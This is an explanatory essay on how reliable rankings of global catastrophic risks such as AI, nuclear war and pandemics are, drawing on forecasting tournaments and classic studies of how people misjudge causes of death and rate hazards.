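# How reliable are comparative judgments ranking AI risk against other catastrophes?

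## What makes a ranking of catastrophes reliable

Global catastrophic risks are events that could kill a large share of humanity or all of it. The usual list includes nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Scholars, forecasters and pollsters often compare these risks to judge which is most likely or worst. AI's place on the list became widely known in 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by many leading researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the statement, which places extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories agreed that AI belongs on the list but did not say how it ranks against the other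 risks.

One reason to rank catastrophes is that governments and foundations cannot pay for every precaution and have to compare them. *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019), a paper on pooling expert opinion in unfamiliar territory, argues that this comparison depends on the ratio of risk to cost, not on probability alone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that participants asked to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks gave AI the largest share. Even a group who thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI one did this, possibly because they saw AI as short of funds. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's designers, gives another reason for comparing risks in 80,000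 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*: people will go on discussing them anyway, and dated forecasts let later researchers track how beliefs change.

Nobody can check a ranking of catastrophes against outcomes the way an insurer checks predicted car accidents against actual ones. Humanity has never gone extinct, and no one would be left to record it if it did. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The indirect evidence is also uneven. Astronomers can count large asteroids and historians can count pandemics, but no one has a comparable record of AI systems escaping human control.

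A ranking of catastrophes is less reliable when it compares upper bounds on some risks with best guesses for others. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) examines physicists' arguments that a new particle collider would not destroy the Earth. Those arguments rest on the absence of something we should expect to see if the risk were larger than some value. They therefore give an upper bound on the risk, and are equally consistent with a risk of zero. Similarly, eight decades without a nuclear war between great powers limit how high the yearly risk can plausibly be, but don't determine its value.

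### Which outcome, and by when

"Threatens humanity" can mean at least three things. In the 2022 tournament, a *catastrophe* was an event in which more than 10% of humans die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. *Extinction* was a fall in the human population below 5,000. The philosopher Toby Ord defines *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but also outcomes such as a permanent loss of control over the future in which billions of people stay alive. But the term has several working definitions. Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute, in a forum reply collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, describes a study that counted either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", defined partly as world output below $1 trillion a year.

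Ranking risks by extinction instead of catastrophe can reverse their order. For catastrophe by 2100, the tournament's superforecasters (defined below) put nuclear weapons at 4% and AI at 2.13%. For extinction by the same date, they put AI at 0.38% and nuclear weapons at 0.074%. The two orders are compatible because, as one of the tournament's teams argued, a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave isolated groups alive around the globe. A journalist could therefore accurately report that forecasters rank AI above nuclear war, or the reverse, depending on whether the ranking is for extinction or catastrophe.

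Published estimates of the probability of AI "doom" are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from prominent researchers that range from 10% to 99.9%, and notes that many of these researchers give no time frame and that "doom" may mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Some of the spread may come from disagreement about AI, but some of it comes from researchers answering different questions.

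### Who judges

Two kinds of judge recur in this literature. A *superforecaster* is a person with a record of high accuracy on short-run forecasting questions. The term comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the tournament showed that organisers who track accuracy systematically can identify people who forecast much better than the baseline. A *domain expert* is a person with professional knowledge of a given risk, such as AI or nuclear weapons.

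Each has an obvious weakness. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical and economic questions with near deadlines. Domain experts know the subject but may not be good at putting numbers on it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, concedes both that its experts' probabilities may be less well calibrated than forecasters' and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. (A judge is well calibrated if the things to which that judge gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.)

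Researchers usually summarise a group by its *median*, the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 90%. The median is 1%, while the mean is about 19%, nearly all of it due to the last person's answer. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median domain expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. Gaps of this size are easier to discuss in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. For example, 0.1% and 10% are two orders of magnitude apart.

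### Level and order

An *absolute estimate* is a probability for a single risk, such as 2% by 2100. A *comparative judgment* is the claim that one risk is larger than another, or larger by some ratio. Anyone who gives absolute estimates for several risks also implicitly compares them, but one kind of judgment can be accurate when the other is not. Here are three invented judges who estimate the chance that each of four causes will lead to human extinction this century. Humanity can go extinct only once, so if each judge attributes extinction to a single cause, that judge's four figures can be added to give the total risk from those causes.

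| Cause | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 0.12% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pandemic | 6% | 0.06% | 6% |
| Nuclear war | 1.9% | 0.019% | 12% |
| Asteroid | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Total | 20% | 0.2% | 20% |

Judges A and B give estimates that differ by a factor of 100 for every catastrophe, and they would probably disagree about whether any of these risks deserves public money. But they rank the catastrophes in the same order, with the same ratios between them. Judges A and C give exactly the same total but disagree about which catastrophe is most likely to kill everyone.

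A *rank correlation* turns agreement in order into a number. The common version, Spearman's, uses the difference *d* between the ranks that two judges give each item, and for *n* items without ties it equals

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. From the top of the table down, Judge A ranks the causes 1, 2, 3, 4 and Judge C ranks them 3, 2, 1, 4. The differences are 2, 0, 2, 0, and their squares sum to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/60 = 0.2. Judges A and B give every cause the same rank, so for them ρ = 1.

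The correlation ρ can be misleading when the list is short. Without the asteroid, which everybody puts last, A and C rank the remaining items in exactly opposite orders, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. Including the asteroid raises ρ to 0.2. A swap at the bottom of the list also changes ρ as much as a swap at the top, although funders mostly care about the top.

Ord and the tournament's superforecasters are a little like Judges A and B. Ord gave AI 10%, nuclear war 0.1% and natural causes 0.01%, and the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction were in the same order, at 0.38%, 0.074% and 0.0043%. Hadshar and the institute say the two also agree on the ratios, but this seems to overstate the agreement, since AI exceeds nuclear war a hundredfold for Ord and about fivefold for the superforecasters. Ord was also estimating existential catastrophe rather than extinction, and over a slightly longer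 period, so the ratios need not match even if both are right.

### The case for comparisons

Suppose a pessimistic or optimistic judge overstates or understates every risk by the same factor *k*. Dividing one estimate by another cancels *k*, so the ratios between the risks are still correct, and so is their order. This is why *Soft Triangles* holds that a planner needs estimates that are either accurate "or all inflated by the same factor".

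A ranking of risks can be reliable even when the estimated ratios between them are not, because any distortion that keeps larger risks larger preserves their order. For example, a judge who avoids extreme numbers might in effect report the square root of each probability. Risks of 1% and 0.01% would then become 10% and 1%, so a hundredfold gap would shrink to a tenfold one, but the order would stay the same.

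*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) analyses 101 datasets in which people compared items in pairs, and notes that direct scoring can be unreliable because each person reads the scale differently. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of nine AI benchmarks, finds that scores are consistently less reliable than rankings, with score reliability near zero in several cases. Its warning that "reliable rankings do not imply reliable scores" also applies to catastrophes, though benchmarks, unlike catastrophes, can be run again.

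### The case against

The argument above holds only if errors are similar across risks, and they may well not be. If a judge overestimates the risk from AI tenfold and the risk from nuclear war twofold, the judge will wrongly rank AI higher whenever nuclear war is the greater risk by less than a factor of five. The tournament gives a reason to suspect uneven errors like these. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. If each group were off by its own constant factor, the gap between them would be the same for every risk. Since the gap is wider for AI, at least one group's errors must differ from risk to risk.

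The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on shorter-run questions, participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. These questions were about technology rather than deaths, but a person who misjudges the two fields in opposite directions is poorly placed to compare the dangers that depend on them.

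Uneven errors can also come from the method behind a number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the calculation is sound. The full probability of a disaster X is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an expert calculates a risk of one in a million, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1%. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the expert's figure. The same correction barely changes a rough guess of 5% for AI. Because this problem affects tiny, carefully calculated risks the most, a long list may exaggerate the gap between the risks at its top and bottom.

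People's comparisons also may not make sense as probabilities. In *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) grant that comparisons are often more stable than absolute judgments, but point to overwhelming evidence that ordinary comparisons of probability break even the most basic axioms. One such axiom is that an event cannot be less likely than a narrower event it contains, so a flood from any cause is at least as likely as a flood caused by an earthquake.

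In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found that people can judge a specific catastrophe more likely than a broader one that includes it. They asked half of a group of 245 students to estimate the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, and the other half to estimate the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. Professional forecasters made the same error, giving a 0.14% chance to a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and 0.47% to the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

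People still made this error when asked to rank statements directly. When they ranked statements about a fictitious person, 88% put a combination above its less likely component, and statistical training made no difference. Physicians ranking a patient's possible symptoms did so 91% of the time. Some psychologists object that respondents may not read "and" as a logician would. Tversky and Kahneman checked this with the physicians, and 60 of 62 said they had understood a listed symptom as one among possibly several. The error rate fell to 36% when graduate students who had taken statistics courses rated only a few statements on a scale.

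A respondent could easily rank "an AI system designs a pathogen that kills everyone" as more likely than "an engineered pathogen kills everyone" because it is a better story, even though it is a narrower event.

### Five tests

No single check can show that a ranking of catastrophes is right. The cases below use five checks, and a ranking can pass some while failing others.

1. Wording and scale. The order should stay put when the same people answer in percentages, in odds or on a rating scale. Two known sources of trouble are anchoring, the pull of a number the respondent has just seen, and partition dependence, in which a category's share changes with how the list is divided.

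2. Judges. Different people, and different kinds of people, should produce similar orders. Kinnear and colleagues describe a standard way to measure this: split the judges at random into two groups, score the items from each group's comparisons, correlate the two sets of scores, and repeat many times. High agreement is still compatible with shared ignorance. *Soft Triangles* retells the joke about asking 1,000 people the size of the emperor's nose, where the average can look very precise even if none of them knows anything about the emperor.

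3. Period and threshold. The order should hold when the deadline or the death toll changes, or else change for a reason someone can give, as it does between nuclear catastrophe and extinction. Estimates that barely move when the toll rises enormously are a bad sign too, since they suggest scope insensitivity: the respondent is reacting to the topic and ignoring the quantity.

4. Coherence. The numbers should obey the rules of probability. Extinction cannot be likelier than catastrophe, nor a disaster by 2050 likelier than the same disaster by 2100. Full checks quickly become impractical. Four exclusive causes of extinction, plus survival, already generate 32 possible events and 496 pairs to compare. And passing proves little, because Judges A and C are both perfectly coherent.

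5. Outcomes. Where the world has supplied an answer, the order should match it. For extinction it supplies almost none. If humanity survives the century, Judge B will have given that outcome a probability of 99.8% and Judge A 80%, so survival favours B by a factor of only about 1.25. Between A and C it cannot discriminate at all, since both gave survival the same chance. Researchers therefore look to neighbouring questions that do have answers, such as past causes of death or short-run forecasts, and have to argue that skill carries over. So far the tournament gives little support for that: with 38 of its 172 questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk.

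## Ranking causes of death whose true numbers are known

Governments count deaths by cause, so researchers can check whether people compare ordinary risks correctly. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), the best-known study of this kind, used 41 causes of death in the United States. They ranged from smallpox, which no longer killed anyone, and poisoning by vitamins, which killed about one person a year, to heart disease, which killed about 738,000. The list also included broad categories such as "all accidents" and "all disease".

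Two groups compared the causes in pairs. The first was 111 people who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's student newspaper. The second was 77 women from the local League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, whom the researchers took to represent the best-informed citizens in town. For each of 106 pairs, respondents said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely it was. The true ratios ranged from about 1.2 to over 100,000.

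### How often people picked the deadlier cause

The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy depended heavily on how far apart the two causes really were. Averaging the published results for each pair, without the five that involve smallpox, gives these figures:

| True ratio of deaths | Number of pairs | Students correct | League members correct |
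|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 24 | 50% | 51% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 9 | 59% | 68% |
| 4.8 to 22 | 31 | 75% | 83% |
| 45 to 105 | 20 | 81% | 85% |
| 920 to 1,100 | 7 | 86% | 91% |
| Over 8,000 | 10 | 95% | 98% |

When one cause killed less than twice as many people as the other, respondents did no better than chance, though they weren't guessing. Most shared the same beliefs about which causes are common, and on these close pairs those beliefs were wrong about as often as they were right. For example, 99% of the students correctly judged that motor accidents killed more people than diabetes (1.4 times as many), but only 20% correctly judged that strokes killed more than all accidents combined (1.85 times as many).

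The students sometimes chose wrongly even when one cause killed far more people than the other. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, but only 37% of the students chose lightning as the more common cause of death.

The 2022 superforecasters' estimates for nuclear and AI catastrophe also differ by less than a factor of two. If the true risks are that close, ranking them is at least as hard as the comparisons the Oregon respondents failed. Superforecasters may well be better judges than students, but they have no death statistics for either risk.

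### Consistent, agreed and wrong

The respondents' mistakes were surprisingly consistent with one another. Eighty per cent of the students thought accidents deadlier than stroke, 81% thought stroke deadlier than the lung disease emphysema, and 88% thought accidents deadlier than emphysema. On average they judged accidents 26.3 times as deadly as stroke and stroke 10.5 times as deadly as emphysema, which implies that accidents are 276 times as deadly as emphysema. When asked to compare accidents and emphysema directly, they gave a ratio of 269. The true ratio is about 5, and stroke is the deadliest of the three.

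The students and the League members also agreed closely with each other: their average answers correlated at 0.93. After Lichtenstein and colleagues removed the general trend linking judged ratios to true ones, the two groups' remaining errors still correlated at 0.90. So a ranking can be coherent, and different judges can agree on it, even when important items are in the wrong order.

Individual respondents were much worse at estimating ratios than at judging order. The median student's ratios were off by a factor of 22.5 on average, and the median League member's by 17.6.

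### The effect of an anchor

In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause directly. The researchers told 40 of them that motor accidents kill 50,000 Americans a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution kills 1,000. Both figures were roughly true, so a person who knew the statistics would have given the same answers in either group. These are some of the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers):

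| Cause | True deaths per year | Estimate, motor-accident group | Estimate, electrocution group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 43,772 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

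The motor-accident group, who saw the larger number, gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, and their estimate for the typical cause was about twice the electrocution group's. The two groups still ranked the causes in nearly the same order, and their estimates correlated at 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. A few causes that were close together in the ranking changed places. For example, the motor-accident group put asthma slightly above tornadoes, while the electrocution group put it slightly below.

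The usual explanation for such shifts is anchoring. People start from a number they have in mind, adjust it towards what seems right, and stop too soon, so a high starting point leads to a high answer. A more charitable explanation is that someone with no idea how many Americans die each year can reasonably treat either figure as information about the scale. Under both explanations, the level of the answers depended on a number that the researchers happened to supply.

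Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that respondents can anchor on their own first answer as well as on a figure the researcher gives them. In their paired comparisons, respondents gave a modest ratio for the first pair of causes (4.3 among the students) and went on to understate large ratios. When other students compared how common various words or occupations are, they gave a ratio above 100 for the first pair, and the understatement mostly disappeared. This evidence is weak because the subject matter changed along with the first pair, but it is a reason to vary the order of questions in a survey about catastrophes.

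The anchor also affected some estimates more than others. The higher anchor raised the estimate for botulism fourfold but the estimate for cancer by less than 10%. Cancer was about 500 times as deadly as botulism in the electrocution group's estimates and 125 times as deadly in the motor-accident group's. The true ratio is 164,000. Taking ratios therefore doesn't remove the effect of an anchor, as it would if the anchor multiplied every estimate by the same factor.

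The form of the question can have a similar effect. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, used four formally equivalent questions to ask laypeople how deadly various maladies are. The four versions produced similar rankings, which were fairly close to public health statistics, but the absolute estimates varied enormously. Estimates of the chance of extinction also vary enormously depending on whether people express them as a percentage or as "1 in X".

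### Why estimates bunch towards the middle

The respondents overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. In the motor-accident group, overestimates gave way to underestimates at about 800 deaths a year. Leaving out smallpox, the true tolls ranged from 1 death a year to 1.7 million, but this group's average estimates ranged only from 38 to about 87,000. Students also understated large differences when they compared causes in pairs. Stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but for a true ratio of that size, the trend line through the students' answers gives a ratio of only about 1,000.

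Lichtenstein and colleagues preferred two explanations for this compression. People may anchor on a middling value, or they may be able to recall only a few examples of anything, so the number they recall differs too little between common and rare causes. The researchers rejected a third explanation, that people dislike writing very large numbers, because the students who compared words showed no such compression.

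Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, argue that much of the pattern needs no bias at all, since random error would produce it. Let *x* be how far a cause's true toll lies above the average for the list, and *y* how far its estimated toll does, each measured in standard deviations. If the two have a correlation of ρ and follow a joint bell curve, then the expected estimate for a cause with true position *x* is

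E(*y* | *x*) = ρ*x*.

With ρ = 0.8, a cause that truly lies 2 standard deviations above the average will get an estimate only 1.6 above it, so common causes look underestimated. This is regression to the mean. But the formula is the same in the other direction:

E(*x* | *y*) = ρ*y*.

Causes that people *estimate* at 2 standard deviations above the average will truly lie only 1.6 above it, so the causes at the top look overestimated. Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal in estimates by German students. Common causes looked underestimated when the researchers predicted estimates from true tolls, but overestimated when they predicted true tolls from estimates. The two trend lines were not perfect mirror images, so random error probably does not explain everything. The students may also have been reluctant to use high numbers, or may have sensibly stayed near the middle when unsure.

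Readers of a ranking of catastrophes know only the estimates, not the true risks. Because the estimates contain random error, the top risk is probably overrated compared with the others, and the bottom risk underrated. If all the estimates are equally noisy, correcting for this narrows the gaps between the risks without changing their order. But a noisier estimate should move further towards the middle. Forecasters and specialists disagree more about AI than about other risks, so AI's estimate may need a larger correction, which could change its rank.

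### Vivid deaths, newspapers and friends

Since compression preserves order, the wrong orders must come from errors about particular causes. Compared with the general trend, the Oregon respondents gave estimates that were too high for accidents, tornadoes, floods, homicide and cancer, and too low for asthma, diabetes, tuberculosis, stroke and heart disease. They underestimated even homicide by more than half, but they underestimated stroke about twentyfold in the motor-accident group, so their estimates for the two were almost equal. Stroke actually killed 11 times as many people as homicide.

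Lichtenstein and colleagues explained these errors by Tversky and Kahneman's availability heuristic. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which works well unless something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall. The researchers suspected that newspaper coverage was doing this, so they read the local daily for every other month of a year. It reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death, and it reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer.

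Telling people about the problem did not help. The researchers showed one group 19 badly misjudged pairs with the earlier respondents' answers, explained how publicity and vividness distort such judgments, and asked for better answers. The new answers were closer to the truth 54% of the time, compared with 52% for a group who saw the same pairs without the explanation. Hertwig and colleagues later offered some respondents money for accuracy, and this made no difference either.

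The 1978 study did not directly test whether people were recalling examples when they answered. Hertwig and colleagues did, using the same 106 pairs and German death statistics, as well as separate lists of cancers and infectious diseases. Their students chose the deadlier cause 71% of the time, close to the Oregon result. The researchers then compared four accounts of how people make the choice:

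- People count the deaths they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances.
- People go by how familiar the cause feels, which the researchers measured by mentions in German newspapers and, in a second study, by how fast respondents recognised its name.
- People have a roughly accurate sense of each cause's frequency, pulled somewhat towards the average.
- People know only the typical toll of a broad category, such as diseases or natural hazards.

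Each account yields a prediction for every pair. For the first, the researchers asked other participants to list the deaths they could recall. Before a small adjustment for regression to the mean, the predicted share of people choosing cause *a* over cause *b* was

recalled deaths from *a* / (recalled deaths from *a* + recalled deaths from *b*).

If a group recalled 30 deaths from heart attacks and 10 from breast cancer, for example, the prediction is that 75% of people will choose heart attacks. Predictions based on recall from people's own circles and on the roughly accurate sense of frequency fitted the actual choices about equally well, with typical errors of about 20 percentage points. The typical error was 27 points for predictions based on newspaper mentions and 29 for those based on broad categories.

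The two leading accounts differ in whether they can predict majority errors, which measures of overall fit don't show. In 199 of the 736 pairs across the two studies, most respondents chose the less frequent risk. The account in which people sense frequencies accurately but shrink them towards the average can never predict such an error, however strong the shrinkage. The account in which people recall cases from their own circle predicted 162 of the 199 errors, but it also predicted majority errors in 74 pairs where most people were right. Personal memories therefore seem to explain at least partly why people rank risks in the wrong order.

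Later data weaken the case that newspaper coverage leads people to overrate dramatic causes of death. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the Oregon estimates together with a German and a Swiss replication, comparing each cause's true rank with its rank in media coverage and in people's estimates. Media coverage moved dramatic causes up relative to undramatic ones by about a quarter of the length of the list, or roughly ten places out of 41, while people's estimates moved them up by about one place. Only the 1978 data showed a reliable tendency to overrate dramatic causes, and across the three datasets the evidence favoured no effect by about seven to one. In all three, the number of deaths people could recall from their own circle predicted their estimates.

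This weakens the popular claim that sensational news determines which risks people think are common, but it does not rule out a small effect. When Pachur added eight more datasets, the evidence against an effect became inconclusive, and more dramatic causes got slightly inflated ranks on one of his two measures. He also looked only at how many deaths people expect from each cause, not at how frightening they find it, which the media may influence more.

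### When there is nothing to recall

Recalling deaths among acquaintances is a fairly good guide to common dangers. Across the 41 causes, the number of deaths that the German participants recalled had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true death tolls. Recall cannot rank catastrophes that would kill everyone, because the count is zero whether the cause is AI, nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid. People ranking threats to humanity therefore mostly lack whatever made the Oregon and German respondents right about three quarters of the time. Specialists have other evidence, such as past pandemics, nuclear near-misses and the behaviour of existing AI systems, but they still have to decide how much they can infer about extinction from a near-miss or a misbehaving program.

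Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that drama and vividness might distort judgments even more than in their own study when a hazard had no adequate accident statistics, as was then true of genetic engineering and nuclear waste. They had no data on this.

In three surveys in 2020, when COVID-19 was still new, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues asked 4,525 Americans how many out of 1,000 people infected with it would die (*Imagining the Future*, 2024). The median answer was 3.3%, while scientists put the figure at about 0.68%. People who had been in hospital for something else during the previous year gave higher estimates than others, averaging 11.8% against 7.9%. People who overestimated how many Americans have red hair also gave higher estimates. The researchers argue that people imagine a new danger by drawing on experiences that seem similar, including some that have no bearing on it.

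Memories of unrelated experiences can reverse a ranking of risks. On average, respondents aged 18 to 30 put their own chance of dying if infected with COVID-19 at 8%, and those over 69 put theirs at 3.6%. The true figures were about 0.01% and 4.7%. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that older people had lived through many other troubles, and that these memories made it harder to imagine dying from COVID-19. Each respondent judged only their own risk, so this was not a comparative judgment, but ranking the two groups by their answers would wrongly place the young in more danger.

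Pachur's finding that people largely ignore the media's distortions may not extend to unprecedented catastrophes. His respondents could rely instead on deaths among people they knew. No one can do that for human extinction, so people may fall back on films, news stories and well-told scenarios, and judge the catastrophes they picture most vividly to be the most likely. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower AI in a ranking. Many films show machines turning on their makers, but photographs of Hiroshima show what nuclear weapons do, and most adults have lived through a pandemic.

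## Rating hazards by dread and unfamiliarity

The researchers asked the Oregon respondents to compare causes of death by number of deaths. But surveys about threats to humanity often ask how risky or worrying something is and leave respondents to decide what that means. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied such ratings with a method called the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the averages.

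The method began as a reply to the engineer Chauncey Starr. In 1969 Starr inferred from historical data that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards that provide the same benefit, such as food preservatives. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) doubted the assumptions behind this inference and asked people directly.

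### How the method works

Fischhoff and his colleagues gave members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their spouses a list of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, smoking, swimming and vaccinations. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study almost unchanged with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. The steps are:

1. Some participants put the activities in order of risk. They give the least risky a score of 10 and score the others in proportion, so 20 means twice as risky. The instructions tell them to consider the risk of dying. Other participants score the benefits in the same way.
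2. Everyone says whether each activity is already safe enough and, if it isn't, how many times safer it would have to be.
3. Everyone rates each activity from 1 to 7 on nine scales that describe the kind of risk it poses.
4. The researchers average the ratings and run a factor analysis on the averages.

A *factor* is a hidden dimension that researchers infer from scales that rise and fall together. If hazards that people rate as new also tend to be hazards whose effects are delayed and poorly understood, one number per hazard can roughly replace all three ratings. In a two-factor analysis, a hazard's rating on any scale is approximately

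*z* ≈ *aU* + *bD*,

where *z* is the rating, *U* and *D* are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and *a* and *b* are the scale's *loadings*, which show how closely it follows each factor. The ratings and the scores all count standard deviations from the average. These are the loadings from 2013, with the average ratings of three technologies:

| Scale (1 to 7) | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles | Loading on unfamiliarity | Loading on dread |
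|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
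| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Calmly accepted to dreaded | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain not to be fatal to certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

A hazard that is one standard deviation above average on dread and average on unfamiliarity should be about 0.85 standard deviations above average on the "kills many at once" scale. The two factors together account for 84% of the variation in the average ratings.

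Researchers choose names for the factors after a computer calculates the loadings. The 1978 team called its factors "technological risk" and "severity", and the dread scale loaded slightly more on the first (0.67) than on the second (0.60). The names "unknown risk" and "dread risk" became standard later, through work such as Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). The mixture of features called "dread" therefore varies somewhat between studies.

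The results also depend on the scales that researchers supply. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an open-ended survey in which nobody mentioned future generations, although people had expressed concern about them in studies with a scale for it. They also describe an experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky in which people directly judged how similar hazards were. Participants put homicide close to war and terrorism, even though its ratings on the usual scales were very different from theirs. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that there is no single correct map of how people see risk.

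### Four groups rank the same activities

The Oregon team later gave the 30 activities to three lay groups and a group of risk experts. The lay groups were League members, college students and members of the Active Club, a business and professional association. These are some of the resulting ranks, with 1 for the riskiest:

| Activity | League | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
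| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 |

The disagreement over nuclear power is famous but not typical. Over all 30 activities, the League's ranks and the experts' have a Spearman correlation of 0.59, which rises only to 0.66 without nuclear power. The lay groups also differed from each other. The students' ranks correlate at 0.67 with the Active Club's and 0.64 with the experts', so the students disagreed with local business people about as much as with professional risk assessors.

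In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared these judgments with technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the activities. The experts' average ratings followed the estimates so closely that the researchers thought the experts were treating "risk" as another word for annual deaths. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. Lay people's own estimates of annual deaths were much closer to the technical figures than their ratings of "risk" were, so not knowing the numbers doesn't fully explain the difference.

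Four things almost perfectly predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings: how much people dread a hazard, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and the respondents' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine scales, even though the experts described the hazards on those scales much as everyone else did. So they recognised that nuclear power had the features people fear, but did not count those features as risk.

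Part of the disagreement about nuclear power was factual. Respondents estimated how many people each activity would kill in an average year, and how many times more it would kill in a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had calculated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. Someone who thinks an accident with 100,000 deaths has a 1% chance of happening each year should expect it to cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. That person could rank nuclear power very high without giving any extra weight to dread.

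The experts' figures were also uncertain. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report that an official review found that the Reactor Safety Study had certainly understated its margins of error. They argue that vivid images can inflate the public's fears, but that experts can also overlook ways a system could fail because they don't think of them. They conclude that the evidence does not show whether the public or the experts had the more accurate view of the overall risk.

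### What a death count leaves out

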